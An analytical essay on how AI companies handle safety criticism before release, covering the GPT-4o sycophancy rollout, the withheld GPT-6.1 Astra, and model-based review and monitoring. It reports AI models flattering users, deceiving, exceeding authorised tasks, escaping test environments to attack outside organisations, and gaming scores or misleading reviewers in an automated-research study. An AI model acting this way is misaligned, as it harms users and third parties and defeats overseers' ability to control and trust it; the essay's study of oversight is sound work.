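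In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains more fully how the company decided to release the update.

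OpenAI's own experts talk to each new model before launch, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". This time, some of them said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly named sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. Some of the experts were more concerned about the model's tone and style.

OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, though none of the tests it required before launch measured sycophancy. The company had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and measuring their reactions, and these users seemed to like it. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the experts' impressions alone, but decided to launch it.

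OpenAI launched the model despite the experts' doubts and finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version. OpenAI now says launching was the wrong call. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks.

The users' approval was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to win it. One change in the update was an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the company's A/B tests also count. A test that uses the same ratings as the training tends to miss flaws the training introduces, and adding more users doesn't help. The experts judged the model differently, which may be why they noticed something.

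Still, "slightly off" is hard to act on. Suppose one update in ten has a serious flaw, and that experts say something feels off about 60% of the flawed updates and 30% of the good ones. After such a complaint, the chance of a serious flaw is

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 18%

The update is probably fine, and a manager who requires the experts to prove otherwise will launch it. But if a delay would let the company find the flaw, waiting is better whenever a flawed launch would do more than about 4.5 times as much harm as a needless delay (82% divided by 18%). So a vague criticism can justify a delay even if it is probably mistaken.

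OpenAI changed its rule along these lines. It had used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress, not to block launches. It now promised to treat such problems, and problems with reliability or personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. The experts' criticism seems to have contributed to the new rule, but only after the launch had gone wrong in public. If OpenAI held back a model it had planned to release, that would be evidence that it meant its promise.

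### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI did hold back a model in September 2026. GPT-6.1 Astra was the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra, its flagship. OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release the new model only after the Wall Street Journal had reported the decision, as Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, notes. The Journal's story and OpenAI's statement overlap, but some important details come only from the newspaper. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026) and CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* help to separate them:

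| Claim about GPT-6.1 Astra | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI won't release it | OpenAI |
| It fell short on staying within its authorised task and on telling users what it had done | A statement by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems |
| It was less "lazy" than earlier models | Jain's statement |
| OpenAI had planned to release it in October | The Journal |
| Researchers raised the concerns during internal testing | The Journal |
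| It was more deceptive than its predecessor | The Journal, though Ray attributes a similar remark to Jain |

If the Journal is right about October, this case meets the standard. OpenAI's own tests counted against its plan, and it dropped the plan the day before its annual developer conference. The decision also fits the rule OpenAI adopted after the GPT-4o update, although no public evidence shows that the rule caused it.

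A sceptic could accept all this and point out that the criticism suited OpenAI's interests at the time. Its chief executive had just endorsed a call for slower development, and officials and journalists were asking about agents that had exceeded their instructions. Releasing another model with that problem would have been embarrassing. GPT-6 Astra was also still on sale, so withholding an upgrade presumably hurt the company less than withholding a first flagship would have. The case shows that internal tests can stop a release, but not that they can do so when stopping would hurt the company badly. It is also little evidence about outside critics, since they have no part in the decision in any of the accounts.

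It isn't clear how high the bar was either. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that Jain told the Journal the model had done worse than the previous version on two safety tests, but the Journal didn't name them. If the bar is "no worse than the last model", releasing one bad model lowers the bar for the next. On the day OpenAI confirmed its decision, the UK's AI Security Institute published a study of the predecessor. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) reports that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra launched unrequested cyberattacks significantly more often than two earlier models did. The institute tested it with some of OpenAI's safeguards switched off, so the result doesn't describe what ordinary users get. But it raises the question of whether GPT-6 Astra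 would have passed the tests that its successor failed.

Jain also distinguished between using a model inside the company and releasing it. She said OpenAI wants both to be safe but has an extremely high bar for release. She didn't say whether staff would keep using GPT-6.1 Astra. The attack on Hugging Face happened during testing, and deciding not to release a model doesn't prevent attacks at that stage.

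### Pauses and postponements

OpenAI also paused work on GPT-6 Astra itself in August 2026 because of the model's hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models for that reason. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced a further pause on 18 August, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections.

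The pause probably changed the safeguards, but OpenAI hadn't announced a release date beforehand, so outsiders can't tell how long it delayed the model, if at all. OpenAI's own finding about what the model might be able to do led to the pause. In September OpenAI also temporarily stopped training its top models on tasks that involve outside tools. Such a decision about training matters more than one about release if the danger comes from agents inside the company.

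Anthropic withheld its Mythos model in April 2026 because it was good at finding flaws in software, and released a more restricted version in June, according to Veja's *O que levou a OpenAI a abandonar lançamento de novo sistema*. In these cases the companies reacted to what a model could do or had already done. Critics may have helped persuade them, but the public accounts don't mention an argument that changed anybody's mind.

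Companies have more reason to heed criticism before a release they can't undo. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in about a day. By contrast, in July 2025 it indefinitely postponed a model that it planned to let anyone download. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes the company's explanation that nobody can pull back a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, once they are out. In the calculation above, being unable to undo a release makes a flawed one far worse, so a much weaker objection would justify waiting.

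### An assumption nobody had tested

Decision-makers can accept or ignore an objection only if somebody has raised it. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both ran tests after wrongly assuming that their models couldn't reach real systems from the test environment. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

Reviewers could easily miss this. Someone examining the power-grid claim asks whether the exercises were hard enough and whether the testers got the model's best performance. They might not ask whether the exercises could harm a real company, because the claim is about the model, not the test. The people who built the test environment may have thought its isolation too obvious to write down as a claim, in which case nobody had to provide evidence for it.

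A premortem on the test might have caught the mistake, because an attack on a stranger is a natural answer when people are asked to imagine what went wrong. Before every run, a company could also have someone who didn't build the environment confirm that it is isolated.

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI has since deactivated an unreleased model that played a key role in the attack, and it has said it is making its test environments more isolated. These are real corrections, but they followed an attack on another company. The mistake also spread beyond one developer. When companies design their tests in similar ways or buy them from the same supplier, their errors are correlated, so none of them learns much when the others don't notice a problem.

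### California's case against OpenAI

California disputes that OpenAI had no warning, and sued the company on 16 November 2026. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, blamed the Hugging Face attack on an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped from the test environment. If employees noticed the signs and managers dismissed them, then managers overruled criticism, as with GPT-4o. If nobody noticed, OpenAI needed better monitoring, because even employees willing to speak up would have had nothing to report. According to The Standard's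 *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, Bonta has since written that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", which implies that somebody saw them.

OpenAI responds that the state has singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Broadband Breakfast, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Anthropic's incidents support the first claim, but they don't show that OpenAI's culture is healthy, since competitors under the same pressure could have the same fault.

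IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that the state's figure of 80 incidents refers to cases in which OpenAI itself reported losing control of agents during testing, not to 80 separately confirmed attacks.

No court has ruled on any of this. In a separate suit, the Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company about harm to users. That claim is also unproven. A trial could produce dated messages showing who warned whom and what the company had planned at the time. For now, the two suits show what the states believe, but we can't learn from them how often OpenAI listens to criticism.

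### Four days or two months

Even if a company is willing to listen, critics can't change its decision if they run out of time to find problems. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that some testers of OpenAI's newest models got only days, while earlier testers had got months. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were found only after two months of testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Such gains are plausible for existing tests, but less so for finding dangers that nobody has thought of.

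A rough model shows what is at stake. Suppose that testers have an even chance of finding a certain flaw within 40 working days, or about two months, and that the chance of finding it on any given day stays the same. Their chance of finding it within t days is then

1 − 0.5^(t/40)

This gives about 7% for the four days that SecureBio had with GPT-6 Astra, and about 29% for the 20 days that several evaluators consider a normal minimum. The figures apply only to difficult flaws, since obvious ones turn up much faster. More testers would also help, but ten people can't always do in four days what one person does in forty, because some ideas come only after earlier ones have failed.

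The timing of a finding also affects what the company can do with it. If testers report a flaw two days before a launch, the company can delay or go ahead, but it probably can't repair the model. A manager who has promised the launch to customers will then want strong proof. The same finding a month earlier might lead to a repair without argument.

### Who has to prove what

Engineers have faced this problem in organisations with much more experience of safety reviews. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Columbia during launch and hit the shuttle's left wing. NASA engineers asked for photographs of the wing in orbit. Managers didn't obtain them, partly because foam had hit shuttles many times before without causing a disaster. The wing failed when Columbia returned to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

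The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, found that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when NASA usually demanded proof that it was safe. They couldn't do so without the photographs. OpenAI's experts faced a milder version of this problem when they had only an impression to set against good test results.

The board also examined the pressure to keep to schedule. NASA had committed itself to finishing a stage of the International Space Station by February 2004, and managers had a screen saver that counted down to the date. The programme that had to meet this date also decided whether to waive its own technical requirements, and it paid for much of the safety work meant to check it. The board therefore recommended a separate technical authority that would control the requirements and approve every exception to them. NASA headquarters would fund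 it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

The board's proposal goes further than the usual advice to hire independent reviewers. The reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI advise the executives who decide on a release, whereas the board wanted people outside the programme to have the power to refuse an exception. At an AI company, such an authority might control the rule that testers must let a model run code. A product team short of time could ask the authority for an exception but couldn't grant one itself.

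NASA's later experience shows that independent critics can still be overruled. Before a shuttle launch in July 2006, the agency's chief engineer and its head of safety both recorded a "no-go" because of a remaining problem with foam. The head of NASA overruled them, arguing that the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged, and the flight went well. Everyone knew, though, who had objected and why, and who had accepted the risk.

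AI companies would find the arrangement harder to copy because they have few settled requirements for an authority to control. NASA could specify how much damage a wing panel should withstand, but nobody can yet say how much deception in a test makes a model unfit for release. An authority at an AI company would therefore have to write many of its rules before it could enforce them.

### What never gets published

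The public knows about the GPT-4o update because millions of people used it, and heard about GPT-6.1 Astra when a newspaper found out. Nobody outside a company hears about the critic when it quietly fixes a flaw before launch, or when it ignores a warning and nothing goes wrong. Employees who could describe such cases may be more cautious now that OpenAI has dismissed three safety researchers.

This makes it impossible to work out a success rate from the known cases. One company might act on 70 of the 100 serious objections it gets in a year, and another on only 30 of 100. If one heeded objection and one ignored objection became public at each, the two companies would look the same. If the sceptics mean that criticism never changes a release, GPT-6.1 Astra is a fairly good counterexample, but they could still be right about most reviews.

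Companies could easily publish more about how criticism affects their decisions. OpenAI (2026) keeps a public list of changes to its safety document for GPT-6 Astra. In an entry dated 22 September, the company reported correcting results from a set of health tests because of a misconfiguration. OpenAI didn't state there who noticed the mistake, and the entry came 19 days after the release, too late to affect the release decision.

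A log of objections would be more useful. Each entry would give the date, the company's plan at the time, the objection, the answer and the final decision. The company could keep the details secret for a year and still publish how many objections it received and how many changed a plan. An outside assessor could ask a random sample of employees what they had objected to and count how many of those objections were missing from the log.

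## AI systems as critics of their developers' work

Claude writes most of Anthropic's new code, and human review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. People can't check all of this work, so models review it too. Models have also started reviewing safety arguments, including the draft of Anthropic's August Risk Report.

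### Self-critic, colleague or outsider

Suppose a model wrote the program that scores the power-grid exercises, and the program counts a crashed tool as a failed break-in. The model being tested then looks safer than it is. The company could ask several kinds of AI critic to check the program:

| Critic | Nearest human equivalent | What it shares with the author |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same model in the same conversation | An author rereading a draft | Its training and everything it has written so far |
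| The same model in a new conversation | An author who has forgotten writing the draft | Its training |
| Another model from the same company | A colleague | The developer, and probably much of its training |
| Another company's model | An outside reviewer | Probably a lot of public text |

A company's own model can have excellent access to evidence, but it is not very independent in most other ways. The company trains it, writes its instructions and decides whether anyone sees its critique. The model has no salary to protect, but its training could still make it lenient toward the company's work.

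The company can also rerun the review if it doesn't like the result. If a model objects to the scoring program in 70% of attempts, five attempts have an 83% chance of producing at least one review without the objection. A company that publishes a model's review should therefore say how many reviews it ran.

### What the first model critics caught

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model at OpenAI both to write summaries and to criticise them, so that whatever it had learned was available for both tasks. They then asked people to list the flaws in a summary, either alone or with eight criticisms from the model. Some summaries contained a flaw that a person had planted and tried to hide. People found it 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the model's help. The people who had planted the flaws judged a similar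 share of the objections valid in both cases, 73% without help and 71% with it.

The model's criticisms were still less helpful than those people wrote. Larger models were better at criticising their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault, but they may sometimes have recognised a bad summary without being able to explain what was wrong with it. Saunders and colleagues had the model choose the better of two summaries by estimating whether each contained a flaw. This worked better than choosing by how serious people judged its written criticisms to be. On addition problems and reading tests, though, the written criticisms worked better. A company could ask a model for both a list of flaws and the probability that the work contains one.

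Two years later, OpenAI tried the idea on computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors plant subtle bugs in code from ChatGPT and rank critiques of the altered code. The researchers used the rankings to train CriticGPT, which was based on GPT-4. For comparison, contractors with a median of five years' Python experience also reviewed code, typically spending about 50 minutes on each piece.

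CriticGPT caught more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. On code containing ChatGPT's own errors, raters who didn't know who had written each criticism preferred the model's 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also reported more trivial or imaginary bugs than the contractors did. Contractors who worked with it caught about as many bugs as the model alone and raised fewer false alarms. McAleese and colleagues think contractors working alone did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and acknowledge that better human reviewers surely exist.

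In another test, the critic examined answers in ChatGPT's training data that one person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, people reviewed the answer again with the criticism in front of them. In 24% of cases, they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a criticism, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. So the critic found real flaws that people had missed, although some reviewers may have been too easily persuaded by its criticism.

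### Errors in a model's own text

People judge their own arguments more harshly when they think somebody else wrote them, and models do something similar. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how well models corrected errors in what appeared to be their own earlier answers and in text from outside. The average "blind spot" was 64.5%, which means roughly that models failed to correct almost two thirds of the errors in their own text that they could correct in someone else's. For Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, the figure was 41.4%.

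The models seemed able to correct themselves without using that ability. They corrected more of their own errors when the researchers made them continue with a word such as "But" or "However", which is a bit like asking a person to consider the opposite. *Self-Correction Bench* links this blind spot to training on text in which authors rarely correct themselves, so newer models with different training may do better.

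A company can also open a new conversation and present the scoring program as someone else's work. Unlike a person, the model then has no memory of writing it. But this gives the model no new knowledge, so if it counted crashes as failures because it treats that as the correct way to score, it will probably approve the program in the new conversation too.

Stronger models don't necessarily correct a larger share of their own errors. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes a result by Li (2026) in which weaker models corrected their own errors at a higher rate than stronger ones, whose errors were harder to correct. This doesn't necessarily contradict Saunders's result, because Saunders measured whether people found the criticisms helpful, while Li measured whether models corrected their mistakes. Stronger models may also correct a smaller share because only the difficult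 mistakes are left. If a weak model makes 40 errors and corrects 20, and a strong one makes 10 and corrects 2, the strong model's work is still better, but self-review has improved it less.

Asking a model to explain its mistake isn't a reliable check either. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* tested six leading models and found that a model's explanation of an error could conflict with the same model's accuracy and confidence in other conversations. If Claude explains why it miscounted the crashes, an engineer should test the explanation before relying on it.

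### Marking its own work

A model that grades answers may also prefer its own. This is hard to measure because a model that gets a difficult question wrong is likely to misgrade answers to that question, whoever wrote them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes comparing how often a grading model prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a similarly wrong answer from an equally capable model.

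Suppose a judge model prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one 40% of the time. If it also prefers another model's wrong answers to the same questions 35% of the time, only five of the 40 percentage points are self-preference. The other 35 still matter to a company that relies on the judge, but switching to a different judge of the same ability wouldn't remove them.

Companies often have one of their models grade another, so they also need to know whether models acting as judges favour their own family (related models from the same developer). *Who Judges Matters* (2026) tests this with judges that never grade their own answers. It cites earlier studies that found judges favour their own family, including one that adjusted for answer quality. Another study it cites found that judges favour models that behave like them. A company can't rule out this bias just by using a different version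 of its model as the judge.

Some of the larger studies of self-preference used problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) instead studied open-ended tasks, which are closer to safety arguments. Bias is harder to detect in these tasks because people disagree about which answer is better. No one knows how much a model would favour a safety argument written by a model from its own family.

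### Separate authors with the same mistakes

Using another company's model may not solve both problems. Engineers once hoped to protect software from one person's mistake in a similar way, by having several people write the same program separately and a computer take a majority vote of the results. This works only if the programs tend to fail on different inputs.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs without discussing the work with one another. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and had to pass 200 test cases before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran every program on a million further cases and compared the results with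 those of a carefully checked program.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst got more than 99% of cases right. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If they had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

The students hadn't copied one another, and some of the shared mistakes appeared at both universities. Some programmers checked whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring the angle between them, and more than one remembered that the angle could be zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. About half of the faults involved at least two programs. Some parts of the problem may have been hard for everyone, but Knight and Leveson also suggest that ordinary testing removes unusual mistakes and leaves common ones. The same could happen to a safety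 argument that has already been through several reviews.

Supporters of using several programs disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. The original paper concluded only that using several versions may be less reliable than calculations that assume independent failures suggest. It didn't say the method never works. Writing several versions used to be expensive, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with it again now that models write code cheaply.

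*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined three datasets covering 349, 71 and 20 models. Models often gave the same wrong answer, and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast the answers to 568 questions. The models' errors had pairwise correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, and removing questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data made little difference. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but those figures come from earlier research. Some correlation is also unavoidable, because an unlikely event surprises every sensible forecaster.

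These correlations are for forecasts, so they may not apply to flaws in an argument. If they did, two models that each miss 30% of flaws would both miss about 25% of them at a correlation of 0.77, compared with 9% if their errors were independent. At 0.77, the second model would catch only about one in six of the flaws the first missed.

Two models can be confident in the same answer and still be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three versions of Claude on 46 difficult science questions. All four got six of the questions wrong, and when GPT-4.1 and a version of Claude gave the same wrong answer, both tended to be confident. With so few questions, this result is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to treat agreement between two companies' models as confirmation.

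### Voting or collecting objections

If models share many errors, a majority vote may be worse than relying on one good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

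At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote discards a correct answer that only a minority gave. A company using several models to review a safety argument should therefore collect all their objections and check each one, even if only one model raised it. The 98.4% figure overstates how well this would work, because someone has to recognise which objection is right, and one of 15 models will sometimes be right by luck.

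### Anthropic's models as raters

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 narrow categories. Claude then investigated how staff and AI systems did these tasks, and a separate Claude model graded how automated each task was. Anthropic concluded that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, meaning it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

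Claude was thus the subject of the measurement, the investigator and the grader. Neither 凤凰网 nor Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* mentions people checking a sample of the grades. The grader might exaggerate Claude's role because it is biased towards its own model family, or understate it because the records leave out some of what Claude did. Understating it would be the more dangerous error if the company used the index to decide when its models need stronger safeguards.

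Anthropic could check Claude's result fairly easily by asking outside researchers to grade 200 randomly chosen tasks without seeing Claude's grades. If the true share were 26%, random variation would usually move their result by no more than about six percentage points. The sample would be too small to distinguish 26% from 28%, but large enough to show if the real figure was 45%. The researchers would need the original records, because checking only Claude's summaries would repeat any mistakes it had made in its investigation.

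Anthropic also uses automated systems to monitor its agents. According to Mint, one of them flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most urgent go to people. If the automated review doesn't rate some kind of misbehaviour as urgent, people may never see it. Anthropic's staff could also read 50 flagged transcripts a week chosen at random. If one in 1,000 flagged transcripts contained a serious problem that the review missed, staff would have about a 5% chance of seeing one in any week and a 93% chance over a year.

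### A model that reviews its own research

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had Claude Opus 4.8 act as researcher and reviewer. Five copies at a time looked for ways to train faults such as deception or sycophancy out of smaller models. Each copy had to describe its method in writing before running an experiment and couldn't change the description once it knew the result. Other copies checked that the code matched the description and followed the rules, which banned using data from the tests.

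After each run, an automated monitor looked for cheating, and Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious cases. It confirmed 39 cases among 1,601 methods. In 26 of them, the researcher model had resubmitted the same trained model in the hope of a luckier score. In eight, it had tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. (Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating.)

Few human teams would have the time to inspect 1,601 methods this closely. But the paper's main text doesn't describe any human review of the 1,562 methods the monitor cleared, so readers can't tell how much cheating it missed. The monitor also relied partly on the models' written reasoning, which helps only when a model writes down what it is doing. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their researcher models weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

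Two other safeguards gave the results better protection than the monitor alone could. The researchers hid one test by blocking access to it through the operating system, and they set rules in advance against improving safety scores at the expense of usefulness. In a longer experiment on a larger model, the highest-scoring attempt got 48 points but broke the rules by making the model refuse too many harmless requests. The best attempt that passed scored 22. A model judged the refusals, but it couldn't excuse them afterwards because the rules were already set.

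People took part in the study mostly as competitors to the models. Twenty-eight researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and the models' best methods outperformed theirs. The contest was uneven because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the models had many attempts. It also didn't test how well Opus 4.8 reviewed its own work.

The study gives another reason not to expect much variety from extra copies of a model. 98% of the copies' methods for reducing sycophancy used the same basic approach. Their common training may not be the only cause of this similarity, because the copies shared a survey of earlier research and could read one another's results.

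### When cheap criticism is worth having

In Chen and colleagues' study, a researcher model cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers earned $150. At that price, a company can afford checks that would bore a person or take them too long. A model could send test requests to every platform each night to see whether the biological-weapons classifiers were running. It could also check for crashed tools after every low score on the power-grid exercises as carefully as after every high score. People can verify what it finds by repeating the request or opening the log.

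It is harder to use a model to judge whether the exercises resemble real attacks. The model may have learned about cybersecurity from the same papers as the testers and share their assumptions, so the company would still need the engineer who runs power grids.

A model can quickly produce criticism that takes people a long time to check. If it raises 40 objections to the power-grid argument and each takes half an hour to check, an expert will need 20 hours to get through them, even if only ten are right. The company could have the model rank the objections by seriousness, but a model that misjudges the argument may also rank them badly.

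The order of the reviews matters too. When contractors in the CriticGPT study started with the model's comments, they often kept or deleted those comments and less often added their own. People should therefore write down their own objections before they read another review, as METR could do with an internal review.

A company could also plant flaws in safety arguments to find out whether the model and human reviewers miss the same ones. McAleese and colleagues warn that planted bugs differ from natural ones, so the company should also include real mistakes from its earlier arguments, provided the model hasn't seen the corrections.

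A model's approval deserves less trust than its objections, especially when it is reviewing an argument about itself. If Claude points out that a test's scoring program counts crashes as failures, an engineer can check the code, whatever Claude's reason for raising it. But when Claude finds no fault with an argument that Claude is honest, its approval is useful evidence only if Claude is honest, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.
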